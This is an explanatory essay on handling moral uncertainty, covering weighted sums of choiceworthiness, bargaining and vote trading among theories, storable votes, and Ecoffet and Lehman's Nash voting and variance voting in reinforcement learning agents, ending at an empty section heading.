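MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that this extends the usual treatment of uncertainty about facts. We don't use one decision theory for uncertainty about biology and another for uncertainty about everything else, so we would need a special reason to use a different one for morality. Moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise, but that isn't a good enough reason, because the same is true of the thousandth digit of π. Someone who hasn't worked out that digit should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is a 7.

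They illustrate the method with Susan, who is evenly divided over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Option A is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Option C is the reverse, and option B is slightly wrong either way. If we score a slight wrong at −1 and an extreme wrong at −100, A and C each have an expected choiceworthiness of −50, while B has −1. Susan should therefore choose B, even though she is certain it is wrong. The option with the highest weighted sum can thus be a compromise that no theory ranks first.

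The method assumes that these scores share a common scale, so it faces the comparison problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a person who can kill one innocent to save five. That person has to know whether four extra deaths matter more on classical utilitarianism than the killing does on a theory that absolutely prohibits it. Some philosophers conclude that this question has no answer.

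One response is to look for values that the theories share. Total utilitarianism counts only welfare, while a rival might count both welfare and beauty. If the person is sure that welfare matters and unsure only about beauty, she can suppose that a unit of welfare has the same value on both theories. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* proposes identifying classes of theories that share enough principles to support such comparisons. This is persuasive for closely related theories but helps little in comparing utilitarianism with Kantian ethics.

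Others propose that all moral theories already use one universal scale of choiceworthiness and differ only in where they place each option on it. This would solve the problem if true, but it is unclear what evidence could show that two theories use the same scale. If they ranked every possible gamble the same way, there might be no difference left between them for the scale to measure.

### Setting the scale by range or variance

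A third response is to choose a scale that gives each theory fair influence, whether or not the theories are really comparable. Under the philosopher Ted Lockhart's proposal, equal range, we rescale each theory's scores in every decision so that the gap between its best and worst available options is the same for all theories. We then multiply each option's scores by our credences in the theories and add them up.

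If Jenny has equal credence in the theories and applies this rule to her two decisions separately, both are ties, so she may again end up with (−9, −9). If she applies it to all four combinations at once, each theory's payoffs already run from −10 to 10, and she gets (9, 9). Range scaling therefore shares bargaining's difficulty of deciding which choices to combine.

It can also let an option that nobody wants change the result. In the example of Abdullah's charitable grants, if nobody applies to inject rats with chemicals, the two theories have equal ranges and the sum selects the disease project. Adding the rat experiments increases the range of the theory that counts all species from 10 to 70. To equalise the ranges again, we have to shrink that theory's differences between the other options, so the sum selects the cash transfers.

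One way to avoid these changes is to measure the range over every possible option, not just the available ones. But on a theory such as classical utilitarianism, there may always be a better or worse possible world, so its range has no limit.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose giving each theory's scores the same variance, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from their average across all options. To do this, we divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Suppose there are 100 options, and one theory scores a single option at 10 and the rest at 0, while another scores half at 10 and half at 0. The ranges are equal, but the standard deviations are about 1 and 5. After scaling, the difference between the best and worst options is about 10 for the first theory and 2 for the second. A theory that scores most options the same therefore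 has more influence over the few it scores differently.

Vote trading has a similar effect, as a participant in the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* noticed. A theory with normalised scores can't strengthen one preference without weakening its others. Another participant found the case for normalising by variance more convincing than the case for normalising by range. Researchers have since tried variance scaling in learning systems.

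Variance scaling handles at least some theories with unlimited ranges, but it requires a decision about how to count possible options. If we counted ten options of the outstanding kind among the hundred, the difference for the first theory would fall from about 10 to 3.3. There are infinitely many possible options and no obvious correct way to assign shares to them. Some theories also don't provide numbers to scale, which is a problem for any weighted sum. Common-sense morality treats some wrongs as worse than others but rarely specifies by how much. Bargaining theory has the same problem, because it also needs a utility function for each theory.

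### Theories that claim enormous stakes

A very improbable theory can determine the result of a weighted sum. Suppose a person has 0.1% credence in the earlier theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person, and that this theory gives driving to work a choiceworthiness of −1,000,000, while all her other theories give it 10. The expected choiceworthiness of driving is about 10 − 1,000 = −990, compared with 0 for staying at home. The weighted sum therefore implies that she should never drive, although she is almost certain that driving is fine.

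The problem is worse if an absolute prohibition counts as an infinite loss, since any credence in it would then decide the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative that keeps the numbers finite. We could cap the value of saving lives at 100, however many people are saved, and value killing an innocent person at −1,000. A theory with these values would never permit killing one person to save others, but at 1% credence it would add only −10 to the weighted total for a killing.

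Scaling limits the problem further. If every theory's range is 1, a theory with 0.1% credence can change the difference between two options by at most 0.001. Variance scaling provides weaker protection. If a theory ranks all but one of 10 million options equally, the remaining option is about 3,160 units away from the others after scaling. At 0.1% credence, the weighted difference is about 3.2, enough to outweigh a theory that has nearly all the credence and splits the options into two equal halves. The improbable theory has that much influence only because it ranks all the other options equally.

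Defenders of expected choiceworthiness can also reply that ordinary gambles raise the same problem. *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill 2024) gives the example of the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ dollars if this takes *n* tosses. The expected payment is 1 + 1 + 1 without end, so someone who maximised expected money would pay any finite price to play. If there is a good way to limit the influence of tiny chances of huge prizes, it may also work for improbable moral theories.

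Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the parliament's resistance to such theories has a drawback. They cite work by Nick Beckstead showing that any approach to uncertainty must give too much weight to small chances of enormous stakes, give them too little, or sometimes rank options in a circle. This makes it harder to reject a weighted sum just for mishandling enormous stakes. But the verdict on driving is no more plausible as a result, and a person who uses unscaled sums has to accept that verdict or explain why her numbers were wrong.

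### Whether trading is a weighted sum in disguise

Normalising preferences can have much the same effect as vote trading, so trading might just be a roundabout way of calculating a weighted sum. A participant in the *Polymath* discussion suspected this in 2014, and another tested the idea with a small example. A person has credence *p* in theory I and 1 − *p* in theory II. She will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D, each with probability 1/2. Theory I prefers A to B by 2 and C to D by 1. Theory II prefers B to A by 1 and D to C by 2.

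The theories are mirror images, so any method that treats them alike must put them on equal scales. The sum then favours A over B if 2*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/3. It favours C over D if *p* > 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3. Between these values, it selects A and D, so each theory's preferred option wins in the choice where its preference is stronger. Delegates of two equally credible theories would reach the same outcome by trading votes.

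But bargaining produces a different result at higher values of *p*. Suppose we use the Nash formula with the random dictator point. We can ignore the even chance of facing each choice, since it halves all the payoffs. When *p* is 2/3, the expected payoff without a deal is 2 for theory I and 1 for theory II. In the best bargains, A is certain and C has some probability *y*, so the payoffs are 2 + *y* and 2 − 2*y*. The gains are *y* and 1 − 2*y*, and their product is highest when *y* is 1/4. At this value of *p*, the weighted sum is the same for C and D.

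When *p* is 0.7, the gains are *y* − 0.1 and 1.1 − 2*y*, and their product is highest when *y* is 0.325. If the gains are raised to exponents equal to the credences, the product is highest when *y* is 0.415. The table gives the results for other credences.

| Credence in theory I | Chance of C under the sum | Under bargaining, equal exponents | Under bargaining, credences as exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
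| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The weighted sum switches completely from D to C at 2/3, while bargaining raises the chance of C gradually. No scaling rule that treats the two theories alike can reproduce the bargaining result, so trading is not a weighted sum with a fixed scale.

Someone could cite Harsanyi's theorem to reply that we can always find weights that fit the bargain afterwards. The participant who did the calculation accepts this but points out that the weights may have to change with the theories' preferences and the person's credences, as they do in this example. The bargain mixes C and D, so the weights must make C and D equally good. This requires counting each unit of theory II's utility as 3/4 of a unit of theory I's when *p* is 0.6, 7/6 when *p* is 0.7, and 4.5 when *p* is 0.9. Theory II's scale has to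 grow sixfold as the person loses confidence in the theory, even though its preferences stay the same. We also can't work out the scale without first solving the bargain. Even then, every mixture of C and D has the same weighted sum, so the sum doesn't explain why C should have a chance of 0.33.

The original theorem concerns one group with one set of preferences, so it doesn't require the weights to stay the same when those preferences change. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) proves an analogue for rules that must handle many possible sets of preferences. Bargaining also violates Harsanyi's second premise when it ranks a lottery above each of the lottery's possible results, as it did with James's coin toss.

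Some people would rather give up that premise than the lottery. In the comments on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, one participant imagines two agents, one that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI certain to make either product would leave the other agent worse off than fighting would, but a fair coin toss would give each agent a 50% chance. A weighted sum can at best score the toss equal to the better of the two certain outcomes.

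The participants discuss tossing the coin first and then building an AI that consistently pursues whatever the coin selects. This satisfies the axioms after the toss and gives both agents a fair chance beforehand. The objection is that the agents have already made the difficult decision before the AI exists, so its preferences don't represent their joint preferences. For a single person, one toss could also settle which of her subagents controlled everything she did afterwards.

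### Compromises that a sum cannot select

Newberry and Ord use a diagram to argue that weighted sums are bad at finding compromises. It plots each option by its choiceworthiness according to two theories, one on each axis. Options with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the weights. To find the best option, we start with a line beyond all the points and slide it towards the origin until it touches one. Suppose one option is excellent on the first theory and barely acceptable on the second, and another option is the reverse. The sliding line will never touch a compromise first if the compromise lies below the straight line joining these two options.

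For example, suppose option A is worth 10 to theory I and 1 to theory II, and option B is worth 1 to theory I and 10 to theory II. If theory I has weight *w* and theory II has weight 1 − *w*, A scores 1 + 9*w* and B scores 10 − 9*w*. At least one of these scores is always 5.5 or more, so a compromise worth 5 to both theories can't win with any weights. A compromise worth 6 to both can win, but only if *w* is between 4/9 and 5/9.

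Newberry and Ord find it intuitive that neither extreme is acceptable when there is a reasonable compromise. But a coin toss between A and B is worth 5.5 to each theory, so both would prefer it to the compromise, which is worth 5. Their own parliament would also reject the compromise if this were its only decision. Without a deal, delegates who expect the lottery to decide the vote expect payoffs on the line between A and B. The compromise lies below that line, and no point below it is better for both theories than a point on it. Approval voting could select the compromise, for instance if delegates approved any option worth at least half as much as their favourite.

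The parliament differs from the weighted sum when the compromise is worth 6. Suppose 70 delegates support A and 30 support B. A's supporters expect 7.3 from the lottery, and B's expect 3.7. If 30 delegates from each side switch to the compromise, both sides gain, with expectations of 7.6 and 4. The compromise then wins the real count by 60 votes to 40. A weighted sum with the same scales and credences selects A, which scores 7.3 against 6. If the delegates make every trade that benefits both sides, the parliament selects the compromise whenever the credence in each theory is between about 28% and 72%. The sum selects it only between about 44% and 56%.

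The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted version of expected utility theory can favour such compromises without any trading, because it can give extra weight to bad outcomes. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord are open to using it, as long as we treat factual and moral uncertainty alike. An option with two possible values is worth the worse value plus the difference between the two multiplied by some function of the chance of getting the better one. If we square that chance, A is worth 1 + 0.7² × 9 = 5.41 at 70% credence in theory I, and the compromise worth 6 wins. At 50% credence, A and B are worth only 3.25 each, so even the compromise worth 5 wins. This method still requires a common scale, and it gives up one of the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem, as bargaining does.

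## Vote budgets in learning systems

A subagent with a fixed budget of votes for a series of decisions can also shift its influence towards the decisions it cares about most. It needs no trading partner or common scale for comparing preferences between subagents, because each subagent uses its own votes where it expects them to do the most good.

### Saving votes

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed a system of this kind, *storable votes*, in 2005. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) shows why a minority needs it, using an example with 100 citizens and three proposals. A group of 55 wants all three to pass, and a group of 45 wants all three to fail. Members of the larger group value winning at 3 on the first proposal, 2 on the second and 1 on the third, while members of the smaller group value it at 1, 2 and 3. Under majority rule the larger group wins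 every time, even on the third proposal, which matters least to it and most to the smaller group. Vote trading can't help the minority because it has nothing to offer, like subagent II under simple majority in the two-bill example.

With storable votes, each voter has one regular vote for each proposal and some bonus votes to add to any of them. Casella and colleagues analyze a case in which three majority voters and two minority voters, each with two bonus votes, decide on two proposals in turn. If the members of each group share the same stakes and act together, the groups are in effect two subagents with 12 and 8 votes in total. When they vote on the first proposal, neither knows how much it will care about the second.

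Their solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no player can do better by changing only its own plan. On the first proposal, the minority casts its 2 regular votes if its stake is below average and 6 votes if it is above. The majority casts 5 votes if its stake is below average and 7 if it is above. If the first proposal matters little to the minority and a lot to the majority, the majority wins it by 7 votes to 2 but has only 5 left, so the minority wins the second by 6 to 5. On average the minority wins a quarter of the proposals, but never both in a pair.

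A minority with less than 40% of the voters never wins in this two-proposal version, because it can put at most three votes per member on one proposal, while the majority can put two per member on each. A longer series of decisions helps smaller subagents. If a subagent with a share *w* of the votes can save all its votes from *k* decisions for one of them, it has *kw* votes there, against 1 − *w* from an opponent that spreads its votes evenly. With 10% of the votes, it needs at least ten decisions to win. A theory with 10% of the delegates in the moral parliament needed only six decisions, because a vote trade takes votes away from the other side as well as adding them.

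People seem able to use the system. Casella and colleagues tested it on students in small committees, and the minority won about as often as the theory predicted. The students cast more votes when they had more at stake, though not always the equilibrium number. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2020) used two samples of California residents and four initiatives prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. Storable votes again produced some minority victories, and measured total welfare was higher than under majority voting.

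The theory is less clear about total welfare. For a committee split into groups of three and two, with the same stakes within each group, it predicts that storable votes will capture 60% of the possible gain over deciding at random, compared with 53% for majority voting. When stakes differ within a group, storable votes capture 71% and majority voting 75%. Calculating these totals requires comparing stakes between voters, which Casella and colleagues justify by assuming that everyone's stakes come from the same distribution. For subagents, that assumption amounts to choosing a common scale, which they don't need in order to spend their votes.

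### When no plan is stable

Budgets can sometimes produce the same result as a trade. Suppose subagents I and II each have 100 votes to divide between the two bills, and a bill passes if it has more votes for it than against it. Subagent I puts all its votes on bill 1 and subagent II puts all its votes on bill 2. Both bills pass and each subagent gets 3, as if they had traded. Neither can gain by changing its plan. Subagent I could pass bill 1 with a single vote, but its other 99 votes would not be enough to defeat bill 2 against subagent II's 100.

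This changes if subagents I and II have 120 and 80 votes, in proportion to the original 60 and 40. If II puts all 80 on bill 2, subagent I can put 1 vote on bill 1 and 119 against bill 2, which gives it its best payoff, 4. But II would then do better to block bill 1, which takes only one vote. Subagent I would have to reinforce bill 1, and once it has moved enough votes there, II can pass bill 2 again. For any pair of definite plans, at least one subagent has a reason to change, so the only equilibrium involves randomising. Subagent I can play safe by putting 81 votes on bill 1, and II can then pass bill 2, for payoffs of (3, 3). But subagent I gets more whenever it guesses correctly how II will vote.

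### Nash voting

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020; published at a conference in 2021), Ecoffet and Lehman built a contest of this kind into a learning system. A separate voting module represents each moral theory, and the modules together control one agent. Each theory has a reward function that scores the agent's actions and their immediate results.

Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the scale of its rewards. They rejected lotteries because an agent makes many small decisions. If a theory with 0.1% credence favoured shutting down the internet forever, an agent that drew a theory at random at every step would have a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 steps, and would do so eventually.

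Under their alternative, *Nash voting*, every module starts an episode (one run through a problem) with the same budget. At each step, it votes for or against every available action, with votes of any size. The system multiplies each module's votes by the credence in its theory, adds up the results and carries out the action with the highest total. It then deducts the cost of each module's votes from its budget. If the votes would cost more than the module has left, the system scales them down to fit, and the module has no budget until the next episode. Nash voting and the Nash bargaining solution are both named after John Nash but are otherwise unrelated.

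In slides also titled *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Lehman and Ecoffet work through a vote on whether to divert a runaway trolley. A theory with 20% credence and a budget of 3.5 votes +1 for doing nothing and −2 for diverting, which uses 3 and leaves 0.5. A theory with 80% credence and a budget of 2.1 votes −0.5 for doing nothing and +1 for diverting, which uses 1.5 and leaves 0.6. Weighted by credence, the votes total 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 for doing nothing and −0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4 for diverting, so the agent diverts the trolley.

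In this example, each vote uses an amount of budget equal to its size, so doubling a vote doubles the budget it uses. Under a quadratic cost, it would use four times as much. Ecoffet and Lehman note that economists generally favour the quadratic cost, but they found training more stable without it and used the simpler cost for their main results.

They apply credence to the votes and not to the budgets, because with a quadratic cost, budgets proportional to credence would give a theory more votes if it were split in two. Suppose utilitarianism has 60% credence and deontology, which judges actions by rules, has 40%. Budgets of 0.6 and 0.4 would buy √0.6 ≈ 0.77 and √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes, so utilitarianism would win. If the designer split deontology into two versions with 20% credence each, together they would buy 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes, and deontology would win with the same total credence.

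Each module in the experiments was a small neural network. It received the state of the problem, the credences and its remaining budget, and a standard learning algorithm trained it to collect as much reward as possible for its own theory. The modules learned at the same time, so each had to adapt to opponents that were also changing. The aim was a Nash equilibrium, in which neither module could collect more reward by changing only its own votes. Training doesn't guarantee that the modules will reach an equilibrium, and some problems may not have a stable one.

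### Variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman's second method, *variance voting*, leaves the modules no choice about how to vote. Module *i*'s vote for action *a* in state *s* is

*V*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) = (*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *μ*ᵢ(*s*)) / *σ*ᵢ.

Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward under theory *i* if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the joint vote, and *μ*ᵢ(*s*) is the average of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) over the available actions. To find *σ*ᵢ, the system calculates the variance of *Q*ᵢ across the actions in each state, averages these variances over all the states the agent meets and takes the square root. The system again weights the votes by credence and picks the action with the highest total.

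The formula follows from a budget with a quadratic cost if each module's votes must accurately represent its preferences. The module can then choose only where to centre its votes and how much to scale them. Adding the same amount to every vote uses budget without affecting which action wins, so the module uses the least budget by centring on the average. It should then scale its votes so that it expects to use the whole budget, which it does by dividing by *σ*ᵢ. The result is a sequential version of the variance scaling that philosophers have proposed as a common scale. Because *σ*ᵢ is an average over many states, a module still votes more strongly in states where the choice of action matters more according to its theory.

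### The trolley experiments

The agent moves around a small grid while a trolley heads for *X* people. If the agent stands on a switch in time, the trolley turns and hits one bystander instead. Under utilitarianism, diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores −*X*. Under deontology, which counts only harm the agent causes, the scores are −1 and 0. During training, *X* varied between 1 and 10.

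Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence determined the decision however many people were on the track. With only one decision to make, neither module gained anything by saving votes, so each spent its whole budget. Ecoffet and Lehman call this flaw *stakes insensitivity*. Variance voting did respond to the stakes. The table illustrates this by giving the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent diverts the trolley, and includes a weighted sum of raw rewards for comparison.

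| Method | *X* = 2 | *X* = 5 | *X* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash voting | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Variance voting | 84% | 57% | 37% |
| Weighted sum | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Weighted sum, deontology's scores × 10 | 91% | 71% | 53% |

The figures for variance voting and the weighted sums come from applying the formulas to a single choice between two actions, with *X* equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10. The trained agents also had to walk to the switch, so their exact boundaries may differ. Multiplying deontology's scores by ten greatly changes the weighted sum but has no effect on variance voting, as Ecoffet and Lehman confirmed in their experiments.

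When each episode contained two trolley problems in a row, Nash voting became partly sensitive to the stakes. If few people were in danger in the first problem, the modules kept some of their budget for the second. Storable votes rely on this behaviour, which disappears at the last decision of an episode.

In another environment, the agent could do nothing, divert the trolley towards two people, or stop it by pushing a large man onto the track. Pushing the man is best under utilitarianism and doing nothing is best under deontology. Diverting the trolley is a compromise that saves most of the people and avoids the action that is worst under deontology. Variance voting could select this compromise, but Nash voting could not. When there is only one decision and each vote uses up budget equal to its size, a module with more than half the credence can outvote all the others combined by putting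 its whole budget on its favourite action, so Nash voting works just like simple majority.

Ecoffet and Lehman blame the lack of compromise on *tactical voting*, in which a module exploits information about its particular opponents. They retrained the modules against randomly drawn opponents, so that a module could not identify whether it faced a utilitarian, a deontologist or a variant of deontology. Compromise then became possible, because a module that can't predict which opponents it will face has more reason to support its second choice.

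These results are more illustrations than measurements, because Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once and, where training didn't settle, reported the result that seemed to them most representative. Nash voting was the most unstable. It never settled when they combined the compromise problem with two decisions per episode, and they could not tell whether an equilibrium existed.

### Where the two methods fail

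Adding an action that no theory favours can change the outcome of variance voting. Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrated this with a "doomsday" action that would harm many people. Suppose *X* is 5, both theories have equal credence, and the agent faces only this one decision. The scaled difference between diverting the trolley and doing nothing is 2 for each theory, so the vote is a tie. Now add a doomsday action that neither theory would ever choose. It scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The scaled differences fall to 0.03 for utilitarianism and 0.22 for deontology, so the agent does nothing.

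The rat experiments distorted Abdullah's choice of charity in the same way. Removing options that every theory rejects would help only until a theory with a tiny credence favoured one of them. Nash voting avoided the problem in the experiments.

Variance voting can also cycle between policies. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case with two equally credible theories and two paths. When the agent takes one path, the first theory's average variance is slightly lower than the second's, so the first theory's votes are slightly larger, and they favour the other path. Once the agent switches, the variances reverse and the votes favour switching back. The agent would settle only if it took each path half the time.

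Nash voting has a different weakness: modules may gain by making others waste their budgets. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a module could steer the agent towards situations in which the other modules strongly disagree, let them exhaust their votes and then control what follows. They also speculate that Nash voting can miss Pareto improvements, since Nash equilibria in general can, but offer no proof.

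A vote budget lets each subagent set its own priorities, but it gives two subagents no way to stop spending votes against each other. Suppose two subagents have 10 votes each. Plan 1 is worth +5 to one and −5 to the other, and it passes by simple majority. Plan 2 is worth 4 to both but needs 15 votes. If one subagent puts all its votes behind plan 1 and the other puts all its votes against it, both plans fail and both subagents get 0. Neither can improve on this alone, because 10 votes are not enough for plan 2. If they agreed to move all their votes to plan 2, they would both get 4. The agreement would have to be binding, because the supporter of plan 1 could otherwise move one vote back and pass that plan as well.

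### Modules that compete for one body

A voting module's value estimates also need to reflect what the agent is likely to do next. In another of Ecoffet and Lehman's environments, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push him. The lie is acceptable under utilitarianism and wrong under deontology, though much less wrong than pushing. Lying and then not pushing is therefore pointless under utilitarianism and still wrong under deontology, yet agents trained with a common method called Q-learning often did this. Q-learning estimates an action's value for a module by assuming that the agent will then do what is best for that module. The utilitarian module therefore voted strongly for the lie, as a step towards saving the people on the track, and then lost the vote on pushing.

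Russell and Zimdars had identified this problem in 2003, in their design for an arbitrator that adds up the rewards its subagents expect. They showed that the whole agent behaves optimally by the standard of the summed rewards if each subagent learns by Sarsa, which estimates an action's value from what the whole agent actually does next. Separate Q-learners make its behaviour worse by that standard. When Ecoffet and Lehman used a version of Sarsa for variance voting, the pointless lie almost disappeared. Their Nash voting modules also largely avoided it.

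An older design has modules compete instead of adding up their votes. In the 1990s, programmers usually settled conflicts between a robot's goals by hand, which took a good deal of tuning. Humphrys (1996) observed this in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, which compares eight ways to learn a solution instead. In one of his own methods, described in *W-learning* (Humphrys 1995), each module suggests an action with a number *W* attached, and the robot carries out the suggestion with the highest *W*. For example, one module always suggests going to the nest, with a *W* of 9. Another suggests going to food, with a *W* of 10 when the robot is carrying nothing and 5 when it already has food. The robot therefore fetches food and takes it home, although neither module has that as its goal.

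A module learns its *W* when the robot follows another module's suggestion. It compares the reward it expected from its own suggestion with the reward it can expect after the action the robot took, and moves its *W* towards the difference. *W* thus estimates how much the module loses when it is overruled, much as the value of a vote depends on whether it is pivotal. If the robot's action suits the module as well as its own suggestion, its *W* falls towards zero and it stops competing. The module in control doesn't update its *W*. If it did, its *W* would shrink because it was losing nothing, until another module took over, and control would keep switching between modules.

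W-learning has no budget, so a high *W* in one situation doesn't limit how high a module's *W* can be in the next. It also doesn't correct for differences of scale. A module whose rewards are ten times as large will have a *W* ten times as large and will control the robot more often. Humphrys wanted this, because it lets a designer build a strong or a weak version of the same predator-avoiding module. W-learning therefore suits a designer who can decide how much each goal should matter, but not someone who is unsure how to compare two moral theories.

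Humphrys sketches a proof that the competition in each situation will end with a settled winner, but the winner can depend on which module starts in control. In his example, module 1 loses 3 when module 2 is in control, module 2 loses 9 when module 3 is in control, and no other combination causes a loss. All three modules begin with a *W* of 0. If module 2 starts in control, module 1's *W* rises to 3, and module 1 takes over and stays in control. If module 3 starts in control, module 2's *W* rises to 9, and module 2 takes over. Module 1 then loses 3 each time, which is not enough to displace module 2.

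Putting module 1 in control would be a Pareto improvement, since its action wouldn't make the other two worse off. W-learning can't find this improvement, because module 2's *W* still reflects what it lost when module 3 was in control, and module 2 will never learn that it would lose nothing under module 1.

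## Subagents that must all agree

Under unanimity, the highest possible threshold, one objection can stop a change. Weights no longer matter, because a subagent with 1% of the votes can block a change as easily as one with 90%. Without deals, almost nothing would pass. If eleven subagents each decided by coin flip, they would all say yes about once in 2,000 votes. Vetoes also protect whatever the agent is already doing, so the same subagents can reach different outcomes depending on what the agent was doing at the start.

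### Why a committee with vetoes is hard to exploit

The agent in Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* keeps whichever of two pizza toppings it has. Suppose its pepperoni subagent gets a utility of 1 from any pizza with pepperoni and 0 from any other, and its mushroom subagent does the same for mushrooms. With the pepperoni subagent's utility first, plain cheese gives (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushrooms (0, 1) and both toppings (1, 1). The agent accepts a swap only if neither utility falls. It will exchange plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both, but not one topping for the other.

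No single utility function describes these refusals, but that doesn't make the agent easy to exploit. Decision theorists often test unusual preferences with a *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it with what it had at the start, but less money. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and can repeat the cycle forever. The pizza committee accepts no swap that lowers either subagent's utility, so if both subagents also care about money, no series of accepted swaps can end with the original pizza and less money.

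Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over finitely many options, provided they contain no cycle. It needs as many subagents as the *order dimension* of the preferences. This is the smallest number of scales for which the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first is no lower on any scale and higher on at least one. The pizza preferences have an order dimension of two. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

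Wentworth's interest in the subject began with financial markets. Traders compete away easy profits, so it is hard to take money from a market as a whole, yet a market generally has no utility function. Its holdings depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and therefore on its history. The traders will never spontaneously agree to redistribute that wealth. Wentworth suggests that human behaviour may likewise approximate the choices of a committee. One reader objected that conflicts in the mind look more like majority voting. Another replied that unanimity need not be literal, because some subagents may be too weak to block a given decision, and the rest then look like a committee with vetoes.

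Wentworth left the extension to uncertain outcomes as an open problem. Uncertainty turns out to be where vetoes are costly.

### A deal made before the offer arrives

Suppose subagents I and II both have vetoes, and the agent will be offered one of two changes, each with probability 1/2. Change 1 is worth +4 to I and −1 to II, and change 2 is worth −1 to I and +4 to II. Without an agreement, the subagent that would lose from the offered change vetoes it, so both get 0. If they agree beforehand to accept either change, each has an expected gain of ½ × 4 − ½ × 1 = 1.5.

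An ordinary vote trade can't produce this gain, because only one change will ever come up and the loser has no second issue on which to have the favour returned. Instead, the subagents must promise each other what they would do in different circumstances before they know which circumstances they are in.

More generally, if the chance of change 1 is *q*, the deal is worth 5*q* − 1 to I and 4 − 5*q* to II. Both gain if *q* is between 1/5 and 4/5. If *q* is 0.9, subagent II expects to lose 0.5 and will refuse. But they could agree to accept change 2 whenever it comes and change 1 only one time in nine. Each change then has a 10% chance of happening, and each subagent expects to gain 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

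*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) uses deals like this to argue that Wentworth's earlier essay was mistaken. In its example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. The table gives their utilities for the relevant toppings.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to start with anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With vetoes, they keep what they have, which gives John an average of 1.5 and David 2. If each gives up his veto on these offers, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and the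 averages rise to 2 and 2.5.

If they were more likely to start with anchovy, David might lose from the deal. Wentworth and Lorell would then have the two men randomise, as I and II did when *q* was 0.9. The chance that each man gives up his veto is set so that anchovy is exactly as likely as without the deal. The only overall effect is then to make pepperoni more likely and mushroom less likely, which both men want.

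### How deals could complete an agent's preferences

The argument generalises to any three options where the agent prefers B to A but can't rank C against either. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences *strongly incomplete*. The agent can adopt a preference for C over A with one probability and for B over C with another, choosing the probabilities so that C is as likely as before. B then becomes more likely and A less likely. An agent that can commit to new preferences therefore has a reason to keep adding them until no such trio is left.

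Once that has happened, a utility function describes the agent's preferences. If the agent can't rank X against Y or Y against Z, it can't rank X against Z either, because the three would otherwise form another trio. So we can sort the options into groups, with no preferences inside a group. If the agent prefers any member of one group to any member of another, it must prefer every member of the first group to every member of the second. We can then number the groups from worst to best and use the numbers as utilities.

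In the example of the two changes, one of the trio is a gamble that gives an even chance of each change. Both subagents prefer this gamble to no change, but they disagree about how change 1 compares with either option. After their deal, the agent accepts the same offers as one that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with any weight on I between 1/5 and 4/5. The subagents' own interests lead to this function, whereas Harsanyi's theorem derives the same kind of function from premises about the group's preferences.

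Wentworth and Lorell offer this as a sketch and list several weaknesses. One is that John and David ignore the future when they consider a swap but plan for it when they sign the contract. This would make sense if a designer, or a process such as evolution, had set their preferences in advance. If they looked ahead when swapping, the value of each topping would change as they learned more about future offers, so they would have to commit to a policy for responding to news.

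Another weakness is that the subagents may have different beliefs. Suppose I thinks change 1 has a 10% chance of being the offer, and II thinks the same of change 2. Each then expects to lose 0.5 from the deal. They could make the deal worthwhile to both by also betting on which offer will arrive. If each stands to win or lose something worth 1 on its own scale, each expects to gain 0.8 from the bet, so the deal and the bet together are worth 0.3 to each.

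Readers raised further difficulties in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* One pointed out that making contracts takes resources and that, by a theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite, rational traders with private information can't always reach an efficient bargain. Another raised the problem of irreversible changes. Two people might agree in principle to pass through a state in which one of them is dead on the way to a state both prefer, but the second step will never be available. Wentworth accepted that when some trades have no chance of occurring, the argument may show only that the agent has nothing against completing its preferences.

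### What the argument assumes about choice

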